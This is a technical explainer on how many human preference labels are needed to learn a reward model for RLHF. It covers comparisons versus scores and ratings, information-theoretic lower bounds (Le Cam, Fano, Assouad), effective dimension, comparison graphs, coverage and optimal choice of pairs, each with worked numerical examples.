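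Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task with a known answer. But in the tagline task, the closest to judging a chatbot's style, people who compared disagreed slightly more than people who scored. A disagreement rate of 44% implies an error rate of about 33% if taglines have a right answer, but it can't be converted to an error rate if taste varies. Comparing was also faster per task, although workers saw the items in pairs and so probably gave fewer answers. The exact error rates should be treated with some caution, because the 2014 paper gives a scoring error of 46% for distances between cities and the 2015 paper gives 20%.

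A score contains more detail than a comparison, so the format with fewer errors per judgment does not necessarily give better estimates. Both papers address this using minimax risk. Suppose people make n judgments, spread evenly over d items. If the scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the average squared error per item is ds²/n. Comparisons with normally distributed noise follow the same formula, multiplied by a constant that depends on how far apart the rewards are relative to the noise. Doubling the number of judgments halves the squared error in either format, so which format is better depends on the noise per judgment and the range of rewards, not on the number of judgments.

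However, that constant is poorly determined. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the upper and lower bounds in the 2014 paper differ by a factor of more than 500 million. Shah and colleagues leave narrowing this range to future work.

When two items have nearly equal rewards, a standard large-sample calculation shows that a comparison contains 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information in a numerical report of their difference with the same noise. Reducing the number to a yes or no therefore loses only about a third of the information. Each comparison also bears on two items, while a score bears on one. Allowing for both effects, comparisons give the smaller error if their noise is less than about 1.13 times the noise in a score. If people compared items by subtracting two independent scores, the noise would be 1.41 times as large as in one score, and scoring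 would give the smaller error. Comparisons become less informative as the gap between rewards grows, because their outcomes become predictable.

For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values 100 times, each time from the answers of five randomly chosen workers. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had barely reduced the noise, scores had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons gave the more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

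### Ratings on a coarse scale

Most websites collect ratings coarser than a score out of 100, such as a thumbs up or a number of stars. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) models a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one at the threshold of approval. This shows why ratings are poor at separating good answers from excellent ones.

Suppose one answer is 3 units of reward above the threshold, another is 4 units above it, and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry curve. The first gets a thumbs up 95% of the time and the second 98%. Rating each answer once helps to rank them only if the two ratings differ, which happens 6% of the time. Together, the two ratings carry 0.01 bits about which answer is better, while a single direct comparison carries 0.16 bits. Raising the threshold to halfway between the answers would increase the information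 from the two ratings to 0.08 bits.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users who rate consistently but whose thresholds are unknown, and finds that a fine-grained ranking takes more ratings than comparisons even without noise. Ratings are still useful for a first sorting because they are quick to give and a single one can rule out a bad answer. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) likewise finds comparisons far more effective than ratings once the contenders for the top places are clear. Fageot and colleagues report that, for a fixed budget, a mixture can beat either format alone if the order of the best items matters most and an algorithm directs the comparisons towards them.

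### Strength of preference

Annotators can also say how much better one answer is than another. A four-point scale, from "much worse" to "much better", raises the maximum information per label from one bit to two. Whether the extra bit carries information about reward depends on how annotators use the scale.

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that discarding the strength levels can improve a ranking. This result depends largely on their model's assumption that, once a person has decided which item is better, the probability of each strength level is the same whether the reward gap is large or small. The levels therefore carry no information about the gap, and a ranking method that adds them up adds noise. A method based on the model would ignore them and lose nothing. Xu and colleagues also report supporting evidence from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, but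 the proof does not apply to annotators who reserve "much better" for large gaps.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*) found that people can usefully express how strongly they prefer an answer when the scale is familiar. They collected over 25,000 judgments from five annotators of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained only on which answer was preferred. The test favours the first model, since it predicts the same kind of quantity it was trained on. Even so, the amounts must have contained a consistent signal, because pure noise would not have improved predictions for new pairs.

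Monetary values also allow comparisons across prompts. One high-priced example replaced an error message with a full answer about data structures, while a low-priced one made an already accurate definition slightly more formal. Ordinary comparison labels would record each as one win.

### Rankings of several answers

A person who ranks K answers picks one of K! possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ K! bits. This limit is 2.6 bits for three answers, 4.6 for four and 12.3 for seven. A ranking of seven answers can be split into 21 pairwise comparisons, but together they still carry at most 12.3 bits, not 21, because some results follow from others. If a beats b and b beats c, the ranking must also put a above c.

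As with single comparisons, noise keeps the information in a ranking well below the ceiling. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A person picks the best answer with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of the remaining answers the same way, and so on. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the learner has no idea which answer has which reward. A ranking then carries 0.62 bits about their order. One comparison of a random pair carries 0.26 bits, and separate comparisons of all three pairs carry 0.73 bits in total. A ranking of three answers therefore carries somewhat more information than two separate comparisons, and it saves labeling effort only if it takes less work than the comparisons it replaces.

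Ranking K items takes more effort as K grows. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rankings as richer than pairwise comparisons but more burdensome for annotators, and psychologists have recommended asking people to compare no more than about seven options. Shah and colleagues studied an easier task, in which people only pick the best of K items. Each choice carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 2.8 bits for seven items. For any fixed K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for pairs, and K affects only the constant.

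How developers process a ranking also affects how much they learn from it. To train InstructGPT, an early language model based on RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this converges to the right rewards, but that fitting the whole ranking at once under the Plackett–Luce model gives a smaller variance when there are many labels. Their guarantee for limited data instead favors splitting, because only the error bound for the whole-ranking method grows in proportion to K². They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage of the method.

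## How lower bounds on the number of labels are proved

To turn 0.16 bits per label into a lower bound on the number of labels, a researcher picks a set of candidate reward functions under which people would give similar labels but an AI should behave differently. Any method that estimated rewards accurately could tell these candidates apart, so if the labels hold too little information to do that, no accurate method exists.

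*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes choosing the candidates as something of an art. Adding candidates makes the learner's task harder, but they must be close enough to produce similar labels and far enough apart that confusing two of them counts as an error. Le Cam's method uses two candidates, Fano's uses many, and Assouad's builds a large set from separate yes/no choices.

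### Two candidates: Le Cam's method

Suppose a learner must decide which of two answers is better. The reward gap between them is either +g or −g, and the learner has n independent labels on this pair. People pick the better answer with log-odds βg, where β is Xing's attention multiplier (1 at full attention).

Any decision rule amounts to a list of the label records on which it picks answer a. Let P₊ be the probability that the record is on the list when the gap is +g, and P₋ the probability when it is −g. The rule errs with probability 1 − P₊ in one case and P₋ in the other, so its average error is

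½ × (1 − (P₊ − P₋)).

The difference P₊ − P₋ cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of records. The average error is therefore at least ½ × (1 − total variation), and the worst-case error is at least as large as the average. A rule can err with probability at most α in both cases only if the total variation is at least 1 − 2α.

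Total variation is hard to calculate for many labels because it doesn't add across them. It is 0.24 for one label at a gap of 0.5, but it can't be 2.4 for ten labels, because it never exceeds 1. KL divergence is easier because it adds across independent labels, though it doesn't add in this way if the same errors recur whenever people see the same question. Each label for the better answer raises the log-odds in favour of the truth by βg, and each label for the worse one lowers them by βg. If p is the probability of picking the better answer, the KL divergence of one label is therefore (2p − 1) × βg nats, which is at most (βg)²/2.

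Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures: total variation is at most √(KL/2). With n labels, this gives 1 − 2α ≤ βg√n / 2, or

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²g²),

which is the bound that Xing derives. With a gap of 0.5 and an error of 5%, it requires 13 labels if β is 1 and about 1,300 if β is 0.1. Only the product βg matters, so a serious but hidden flaw can cost as many labels as a trivial one.

The best rule for this problem is a majority vote, which needs about 45 labels at full attention, so the bound is too low by a factor of more than three. Much of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is weak when the two distributions are easy to tell apart. As the error α approaches zero, the bound never rises above 16 labels. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality instead gives n ≥ ln(1/(4α)) / KL, where KL is the divergence of one label. At an error of 5%, this bound is 14 labels, hardly more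 than the Pinsker bound. At 0.1% it is 46, while a majority vote needs more than 150.

The argument also limits how much reward an AI can obtain. Choosing the wrong answer loses g, so the average loss is at least (g/2) × (1 − βg√n / 2). Increasing the gap g makes each mistake worse but less likely. The bound is highest at g = 1/(β√n), where the average loss is at least 1/(4β√n), so no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

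### Many candidates: Fano's method

Suppose the intended reward for a chatbot's answer depends on ten features, such as a formal tone or a list of sources, and people either want or do not want each one. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rewards. If all are equally likely at the start, the learner needs 10 bits of information to identify the intended one.

After reading the labels, the learner guesses a candidate and is wrong with probability α. Someone who knows the intended reward could then reveal whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, they would also name the right candidate, which takes at most log₂ M bits but happens only a fraction α of the time. Together these answers supply everything the learner still lacks, so the uncertainty left after the guess is at most 1 + α log₂ M bits.

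That uncertainty is also equal to log₂ M minus the information in the guess. By the data processing inequality, the guess contains no more information than the labels, so

α ≥ 1 − (total information in the labels + 1 bit) / log₂ M.

If each label carries at most c bits, rearranging gives

n ≥ ((1 − α) log₂ M − 1) / c.

For 1,024 candidates and a 10% error, the numerator is 8 bits. At 0.36 bits per label, the rate when two equally accurate annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the learner needs at least 23 labels. At 0.01 bits per label, it needs at least 800. The earlier counting argument counts every label as a full bit, so its lower bound is only ten labels, even for certainty.

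The two roundings in the proof weaken the bound only slightly here. Revealing whether a guess with a 10% chance of error is right takes only 0.47 bits, and using this figure raises the two answers to 24 and 854. With two candidates, log₂ M is 1, so the right-hand side of the rounded error bound can never be positive and the formula is useless. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the unrounded version in that case. For the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and an error of 5%, it gives a lower bound of 17 labels, slightly stronger than Xing's 13.

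A developer may also not need the exact reward, and might accept a guess that gets at least nine of the ten features right. Each guess is then acceptable for 11 of the 1,024 candidates: the guessed reward itself and the ten that differ from it in one feature. Scarlett and Cevher show that the proof still works when M is divided by this number. The learner now has to find 6.5 bits instead of 10, and the minimum at 0.36 bits per label falls from 23 labels to 14.

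### Questions that depend on earlier replies

A developer can often choose the next comparison after seeing the previous labels. The labels are then no longer independent given the intended reward, because earlier labels affect which comparisons come later. It is therefore not obvious that the bound still holds when the comparisons are chosen cleverly.

Xing proves that Fano's bound still applies when each question depends on earlier labels. By the chain rule, the total information in the record is the sum of what each step adds to the history before it. Choosing a question adds nothing, because the choice depends only on earlier labels and perhaps on random numbers unrelated to the reward. Once the history has fixed the question, the label is drawn from one of M distributions, so its information cannot exceed the largest KL divergence between any two of them. Xing's theorem caps this divergence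 at each step and uses the sum of the caps as the total information in Fano's bound.

The caps must hold for every question the learner could ask, so the bound applies even if the learner chooses the best possible questions. Asking better questions can bring the number of labels needed closer to the bound, but not below it.

However, KL divergence overstates the information in a label. If the reward gap in every question is +1 or −1, the divergence between the two cases is 0.67 bits, but a label carries at most 0.16 bits about which case holds. Xing's theorem uses the divergence, so it gives a lower bound of 12 labels for the 1,024 rewards. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the chain rule uses the 0.16 bits instead, which raises the bound to 50. Their version applies whenever a label is a noisy copy of a yes/no answer determined by the question and the intended reward.

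Neither version works well for some interactive problems. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that the information a learner gathers depends on its decisions, which makes the total hard to calculate. A cap that covers every possible question can be far too loose if a sensible learner would rarely ask the most revealing questions.

One proof method compares the learner's real record with "ghost data", drawn from a reference distribution that does not depend on the intended reward. A learner that reads ghost data can succeed only by luck, which happens once in 1,024 tries on average if there are 1,024 equally likely rewards. If real records closely resemble ghost data, the learner's success rate on real records cannot be much higher. Using the average distribution of real records as the reference gives Fano's inequality in its unrounded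 form.

In *Generalizing the Fano inequality further*, Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026) break the proof into three steps. They reduce each run to a single bit for success or failure, apply the data processing inequality to that bit, and solve for the success rate. They then let the bit be random, with a probability that depends on the size of the loss, which extends the method to other measures of loss, including the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. An AI that is usually helpful but occasionally gives a dangerous answer can have a low average loss but a high loss by that measure.

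### Separate features: Assouad's method

Fano's bound for the ten features limits the chance of getting all of them right, so a guess with one mistake counts as just as wrong as a guess with ten. Assouad's method instead gives a lower bound on the expected number of mistakes.

Suppose each feature adds g to an answer's reward if people want it and subtracts g if they do not. The AI decides which features to include, and each wrong decision loses g. Each label compares two answers that differ in one feature, and the developer spreads n labels evenly over d features.

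For a single feature, such as formal tone, the 1,024 candidates form 512 pairs whose members differ only in whether people want that feature. Labels about the other nine features have the same distribution under both members of a pair, so only the n/d labels about tone help to tell the two apart. This is Le Cam's problem with n/d labels, so the chance of a wrong decision about tone, averaged over all the candidates, is at least ½ × (1 − (βg/2)√(n/d)).

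The same holds for every feature, and the expected number of mistakes is the sum of their separate probabilities. So

average number of mistakes ≥ (d/2) × (1 − (βg/2)√(n/d)).

With ten features, 100 labels, a gap of 0.5 and full attention, Assouad's bound shows that the AI gets at least 1.05 features wrong on average. A majority vote on each feature gets about 2.2 wrong. Fano's bound for the same labels only shows that the chance of a perfect guess is at most 54%, while the majority vote achieves about 8%. Distributing the labels unevenly does not weaken Assouad's bound. The bound on each feature's error falls with the square root of its number of labels, so it rises more for the features that lose labels than it falls for the features that gain them.

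Choosing the hardest gap, as before, gives an average loss of at least √(d/n)/(4β) per feature. This has the same order as the √(d/n) upper bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the standard fitting method. So when each label concerns one feature, no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

A proof that uses only two candidates can miss this dependence on d altogether. Chen and colleagues give the example of linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward that depends on d features. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of d²/ε² rounds, but a well-known family of lower bounds that extends Le Cam's method gives only d/ε². With 100 features, that bound is too low by a factor of about 100.

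### Worst cases and particular cases

All three proofs assume that the candidates are equally likely. They establish a minimum average error under that assumption, and the worst-case error is at least as high. Neither figure describes a learner that starts with better information. If one of the 1,024 rewards has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest, the learner can guess the likely one and reach a 10% error with no labels. The worst-case bound of 23 labels remains true, because this guess is wrong whenever another reward is the intended one. Pretraining can give a language model similar prior information.

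A bound also applies only to the task it is stated for. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that sees someone's answers, without labels, and tries to do nearly as well. In the simplest case, one of two answers is good and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time, Le Cam's method shows that a learner needs at least 506 demonstrations to identify the good answer with 95% reliability. If the learner may instead give two answers and only the better one counts, it can give both and needs no demonstrations.

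Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss. The difficulty remains in practice because the user still has to recognise the better answer, but a developer who can change the task this way no longer faces the original bound.

Worst-case bounds can mislead about how quickly more labels reduce the loss. Le Cam's bound shrinks as 1/√n, but no single reward function keeps the loss shrinking that slowly indefinitely. At a fixed gap of 0.5, a majority vote over 100 labels is wrong about 0.7% of the time and loses 0.003 in reward on average. With 400 labels, the loss is below one in a million. Le Cam's bound falls only from 0.025 to 0.0125, because the hardest gap changes with the number of labels, from 0.1 for 100 labels to 0.05 for 400.

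Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove bounds for particular reward functions. Their setting is the one that Zhu and colleagues studied, with a fixed set of labels. Their algorithm estimates the gap between any two answers by combining the observed log-odds of the pairs that people compared, with weights that keep the variance low. It then picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. For large enough n, its average loss is at most

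exp(−n / (constant × H)).

The hardness H is found by dividing a coverage term by the square of the gap between an inferior answer and the best one, then taking the largest result over all inferior answers. The coverage term is 1 if every label compares the inferior answer directly with the best. It is 4 if half the labels compare the inferior answer with a third answer and the other half compare the third with the best, so the indirect comparison takes about four times as many labels. Halving the gap also multiplies H by four.

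Chen and Tan match this with a lower bound. For each reward function in a broad set, they construct another that has a different best answer and is at most eight times as hard. No algorithm's total loss on the two can shrink faster than exp(−n / (another constant × H)). They need a pair because an algorithm that always gives the same answer has no loss on a reward function for which that answer is best.

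The two kinds of bound are consistent, and the algorithm also has a worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n. The exponential rate is of limited use for planning because it applies only when n is large enough, its constants depend on the range of the rewards, and a developer cannot calculate H without knowing the gaps that the labels are meant to reveal. If some prompts have two nearly equal best answers, H is very large, even though choosing the worse one would barely reduce the reward.

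### When a learner can nearly reach the limit

Fano's bound can be far below the number of labels a practical method needs. For the ten features, a simple adaptive method asks about one feature until one reply leads the other by three, then moves to the next. If each reply is right 84% of the time, this takes 44 labels on average and gets at least one feature wrong in about 7% of runs. Fano's bound for the same error rate is about 25 labels. Much of the difference comes from asking again about a feature whose answer is already fairly clear. The first reply about a feature carries 0.36 bits, but once the learner is 90% sure, the next reply carries only 0.14.

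Noisy binary search comes much closer. Suppose a developer wants to know how many extra words people will accept in return for a worked example, and the limit is between 0 and 1,023. Each question offers a choice between an answer with a worked example and some number of extra words, and an answer with neither. The reply indicates whether the limit is above or below that number. Assume again that 84% of replies are right, whatever the number.

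The learner keeps a probability for each possible limit and always asks about the median, which makes both replies equally likely, so each carries the full 0.36 bits. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who studied a sender transmitting a number over a noisy channel with feedback from the receiver. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) develops the same analogy, treating the position the learner seeks as the message and each question as one use of the channel.

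If the learner may be wrong in 10% of runs, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that the average number of questions is at least 0.9 × log₂ M divided by the bits per reply, ignoring terms that matter less as M grows. For 1,024 positions, that is 25 questions. If the learner must fix a maximum number of questions in advance, *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) proves a bound without the factor of 0.9, which raises the figure to 28 questions. The bound on the average is lower because the learner can give up immediately in almost 10% of runs, which reduces the average number of questions but not the maximum. Known algorithms match the leading term of both bounds.

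This efficiency depends on the error rate staying the same for every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become more common as the search approaches the limit, because the two answers become almost equally good. If each extra word lowers the reward by 0.01, a question 200 words from the limit has a reward gap of 2, and a label gives 0.47 bits about which side the limit is on. At 10 words from the limit, the gap is 0.1 and a label gives 0.002 bits.

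If two possible limits differ by one word, the log-odds of every reply differ by only 0.01 between them. Le Cam's method shows that telling the two limits apart with 95% reliability then takes at least 129,600 labels, whichever questions the learner asks. If the limits differ by 100 words, the lower bound is 13.

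## How the size of the reward class and the choice of comparisons set the number of labels

Assouad's bound covers labels that each concern one feature. But two chatbot replies usually differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else at once, and people can care about each of these to any degree. The possible rewards then form a continuous class, so their number M is infinite and log₂ M no longer measures how hard it is to find the right one. The number of reward parameters, d, measures this instead. How many labels each parameter requires depends on which replies people compare.

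### From a list of candidates to d parameters

Fano's inequality applies to a finite list of candidates, so a researcher picks a finite set of rewards from the continuous class, with every two differing by at least a fixed amount. This set is called a packing. As in the earlier proofs, a method that estimates any reward to within less than half that amount can also tell which member of the packing produced the labels.

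Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Each reward assigns a gap in score between the two answers in a pair, and the difference between two rewards is the average squared difference between their gaps on the pairs that people compare. A researcher can combine and rescale the features so that the compared answers vary equally in d separate directions. Each candidate reward is then a row of d on/off switches, one per direction. If two candidates that disagree on every switch differ by δ², two that disagree on a quarter of the switches differ by δ²/4.

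The switches have 2ᵈ settings, many of them nearly identical. So the researcher picks one setting, discards every setting that differs from it in fewer than a quarter of the switches, and repeats this with the remaining settings until none are left. Each pick removes at most 2^(0.81d) settings, where 0.81 is the entropy H(1/4), so the packing has at least 2^(0.19d) members. With 100 parameters, that is about 480,000 rewards, and any two of them differ in at least 25 directions.

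The next step limits how well labels can tell two members apart. If one reward gives a pair the gap g and another gives it the gap g′, the KL divergence between the two label distributions is at most

(g − g′)² / 8 nats.

With g fixed, the divergence and its slope in g′ are both zero at g′ = g, and its second derivative is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. Integrating twice shows that the divergence is at most (g − g′)²/8. For gaps of 1 and 1.5, the divergence is 0.023 nats and the bound is 0.031. Over n labels, the divergence between any two members of the packing is therefore at most nδ²/8.

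By Fano's inequality, every method picks the wrong member at least half the time if nδ²/8 stays a little below half of ln M. Since ln M is proportional to d, δ² can be as large as a constant times d/n. Hence

average squared error in the gaps ≥ constant × d/n,

and a learner that wants a typical error of ε needs on the order of d/ε² labels.

The constant from this proof is very low. For d = 100 parameters, the lower bound on the squared error is about 1.5/n, while the large-sample error of the standard fitting method is about 4d/n, or 400/n, even when the gaps are small. For a typical error of 0.1, the bound therefore implies a minimum of about 150 labels, while the standard method needs about 40,000. The proof gives the right growth with d and ε, but its constant is too low for setting a labeling budget.

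Shah and colleagues prove the upper and lower bounds that give the d/n rate for d items that each have their own reward. Zhu and colleagues extend the upper bound to answers with any d known features, and note that a similar lower-bound argument applies. Their bound adds ln(1/δ) to d, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure, so with 4,000 features, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the sum only from 4,003 to 4,007. The range of rewards matters much more. The bound on the squared error contains a factor of about 90 if rewards can range from -2 to 2, and about 23,000 if they can range from -5 to 5. Part of that increase is real, because lopsided comparisons, in which one answer nearly always wins, carry little information about the size of the gap. Part probably comes from the proof, which treats every pair as though it were as lopsided as the worst one.

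### Counting the parameters that matter

If answers share no structure, each has its own reward, and d is the number of answers minus one, because comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. This is manageable for 100 advertising taglines. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies of 100 words, and no feasible amount of labeling could identify an unstructured reward over all of them. Learning a reward over that many replies is possible only if the rewards of different replies are related, so that labels on some provide information about others.

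Zhu and colleagues supply this structure by freezing every layer of a language model except the last. The reward is then a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, usually a few thousand numbers. They acknowledge that OpenAI also trained the other layers of InstructGPT's reward model, a case their theorem does not cover.

Using the full parameter count as d gives absurd error bounds. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with about nine billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 labels. d/n is then more than 450,000, so the formula's error bound would be far larger than the rewards themselves. Yet the language model they trained on the reward models' scores improved steadily.

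A parameter costs labels only if it noticeably affects the rewards of the compared answers and the learner does not already know its value. The effective dimension counts each direction by how much of the learner's final knowledge about it comes from labels. Let vᵢ be the variance that direction i contributes to the reward gaps before any labels arrive. If each label carries the maximum Fisher information of 1/4, then

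effective dimension = sum over all directions of n·vᵢ / (n·vᵢ + 4),

and the average squared error is about 4 × (effective dimension)/n. A direction that the labels pin down counts as nearly 1. One that barely affects the gaps counts as nearly 0, however many such directions there are.

Suppose a reward has infinitely many parameters, and the directions contribute variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With 10,000 labels, the effective dimension is only 78. With 40,000, it rises to 157 because the extra labels make it possible to estimate directions with smaller variances. Quadrupling the labels therefore halves the squared error, whereas it would quarter the error if the dimension were fixed. Knowledge from pretraining reduces the initial variances and so lowers the effective dimension.

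Few measurements exist for neural rewards. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained small networks to predict which of two clips of simulated robot movement had the higher reward. The networks had more than 4,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone. After initial training on a small dataset, Zhou and Biyik let the weights change in only 200 directions, and the method still matched or beat four alternatives, including one that trained several full networks. Each run used 60 further labels, too few to determine even 200 directions, so fewer than 200 probably mattered. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of modern language models.

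When a method skips the reward model, the number of labels it needs depends on the size of the policy class instead of the reward class. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches when rewards and policies both have simple linear forms. With a separate reward model, the loss from having too few labels is of order √(d/n). Training the AI directly on the labels gives the same formula with the number of policy parameters in place of d, provided the developer tunes the KL penalty to the amount of data. A simple reward can require a complicated policy, as in chess, where the rules for winning are easier to state than a good strategy. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be larger in tasks with many steps. Direct training can do better when the reward class does not contain the intended reward, because using a reward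 model then leaves an error that more labels cannot remove, while direct training can shrink its error by adjusting the penalty.

### The comparison graph

The d/n rate describes the error on pairs like those people compared, and it holds for any choice of pairs that links all the items. But an AI may have to choose between answers that nobody compared with each other, and its error there depends on which pairs people did compare.

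Shah and colleagues represent the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that people compare. If the graph falls into separate pieces, labels give no information about the reward differences between those pieces. If it is connected, how useful the comparisons are depends on a number called λ₂. This is the smallest average squared reward difference across the compared pairs that is possible when the rewards average zero and their squares add up to 1. It is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. When λ₂ is low, rewards can vary widely across the items while hardly differing within any compared pair, which makes the variation hard to detect.

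Their Theorem 2 bounds the total squared error over all d items. The upper bound is a constant times d/(λ₂n). The lower bound is a smaller constant times the larger of d² and a term that depends on the graph, all divided by n. The table gives the leading terms for 100 items with the labels spread evenly over the compared pairs. The constants differ between columns, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

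| Pairs that people compare | Upper bound, d/λ₂ | Lower bound | Large-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| One item with each of the others | 9,900 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Every pair within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | 6.4 million | 64,000 | 68,000 |
| Each item with the next, in a chain | 10 million | 100,000 | 165,000 |

According to the upper bound, a chain could be about 2,000 times worse than comparing every pair, but the lower bound establishes only a factor of ten. As the number of items, d, grows, the chain's lower bound rises as d³ and its upper bound as d⁴, while both bounds rise as d² when people compare every pair. The theorem therefore establishes that the chain is worse, but not by how much.

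Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all the nonzero eigenvalues, and they prove it for the case where people report the gap between two rewards as a number. The standard large-sample formula for comparisons gives the same result when the rewards are nearly equal. On this measure, shown in the last column, a chain is 34 times worse than comparing every pair. The figure of 2,000 is so much higher because the upper bound is calculated as if labels measured every direction as poorly as the worst one.

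When rewards are nearly equal, a chain also estimates the gap between two neighbours as precisely as comparing every pair would, with a variance of about 396/n in both cases. But errors accumulate along the chain, so the variance of the estimated gap between the first and last items is 99 times as large. Estimating a gap to within half a unit with 95% confidence takes about 6,100 labels for neighbours and about 600,000 for the first and last items.

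The two-group pattern could easily arise in practice, such as when two teams label separate batches of answers with only one pair in common. Comparing everything with one reference answer takes only about twice as many labels as comparing every pair, as long as the reference is not so good or so bad that the result is predictable. It also isn't necessary to compare every pair, which would take 4,950 labels even at one label per pair. Shah and colleagues show that a well-connected pattern in which each item is compared with only a few others achieves the same d² growth.

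They also tested five patterns with 140 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on the circle, age and distance tasks. Comparing every pair gave the most accurate estimates, and the chain gave the least accurate, though they note that real data can depart from the theory when people do not follow the assumed noise model.

### Coverage

Shared features can connect answers even when no chain of comparisons links them, as in the example with factual errors. Learning the reward then depends on whether the compared answers differ in the features that separate good answers from bad ones.

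Zhu and colleagues measure this with a coefficient, Λ, which is high when the compared answers rarely differ in the ways that set the best policy's answers apart. Suppose the best answer differs from a common one only in including a worked example. If every comparison pits an answer with a worked example against one without, Λ is 1. If only 1% of comparisons do, Λ is 10. Their pessimistic method has a loss of at most order Λ√(d/n), and they prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The number of labels needed therefore grows as Λ²d/ε². In the example, the lower share of relevant comparisons multiplies the number of labels by 100, since 99 in 100 are about something else.

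Poor coverage is a particular danger when a weak model writes all the answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* measures how well a starting model covers a target model with a factor C, which is larger when coverage is worse. If the starting model gives the best answer only once in 1,000 tries, C can be as high as about 1,000. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance R between the two models' parameters. The paper proves that any method that learns only from pairs written by the starting model needs at least on the order of C/ε² labels to reach error ε.

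### Choosing comparisons in advance

A developer with a pool of prompts and answers can choose which pairs to send to annotators. For any selection, the variance of the estimated gaps, averaged over the labeled pairs, is about 4d/n, so choosing pairs can only move precision from some gaps to others. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960 shows that some distribution of labels keeps the variance for every pair in the pool at or below this average. For 100 separate items, comparing every pair equally often achieves this.

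Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give a procedure for allocating labels among pairs of answers. Their algorithm represents each answer by d features, calculates how many labels each pair should get, and fits the reward once, after all n labels have arrived. The loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method of selecting pairs can guarantee better than order d/√n.

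When the error must stay within ε on every possible prompt, the number of labels grows as d²/ε², instead of the d/ε² needed for typical compared pairs. Even with the best choice of comparisons, each of the d weights has a small error. These errors partly cancel for most prompts, but in the worst case a prompt offers two answers that differ in a way that makes the errors add up. With 100 features, covering every prompt can therefore take 100 times as many labels.

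The upper and lower bounds on the loss scale the same way but differ greatly in size. With 100 features and a million labels, the lower bound is 0.0002 and the upper bound is about 10, even though the loss in this setup cannot exceed 2. The upper bound becomes informative only after more than 30 million labels. That number is so high because the proofs are loose, and the algorithm itself may do much better.

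Scheid and colleagues also prove that the developer must be able to choose prompts as well as answers. If prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable order and the developer must pick one pair of answers for each, no algorithm can guarantee that the loss will fall to zero, because there may never be a pair that differs in the feature that matters.

### Choosing comparisons as labels arrive

Developers can also collect labels in rounds, retrain the model after each round, and have it write the next batch of answers. *Coverage Improvement* proves that this can save many labels even if the developer makes no effort to pick informative pairs. The first batch still needs about C labels, because good answers are rare at the start. After that the model writes better answers, so the next batch covers the target better. The total is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε). If C is 1,000, R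 is 7 and ε is 0.1, that is about 5,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for a learner that relies on the starting model throughout. (Both figures leave out constants and minor logarithmic factors.)

The paper also gives a method that uses two rounds of labels to avoid the dependence on C. In each round, half the answers come from the current model and half from an optimal design. But the developer has to compute the design over all possible answers to every prompt, which is hardly practical for free text.

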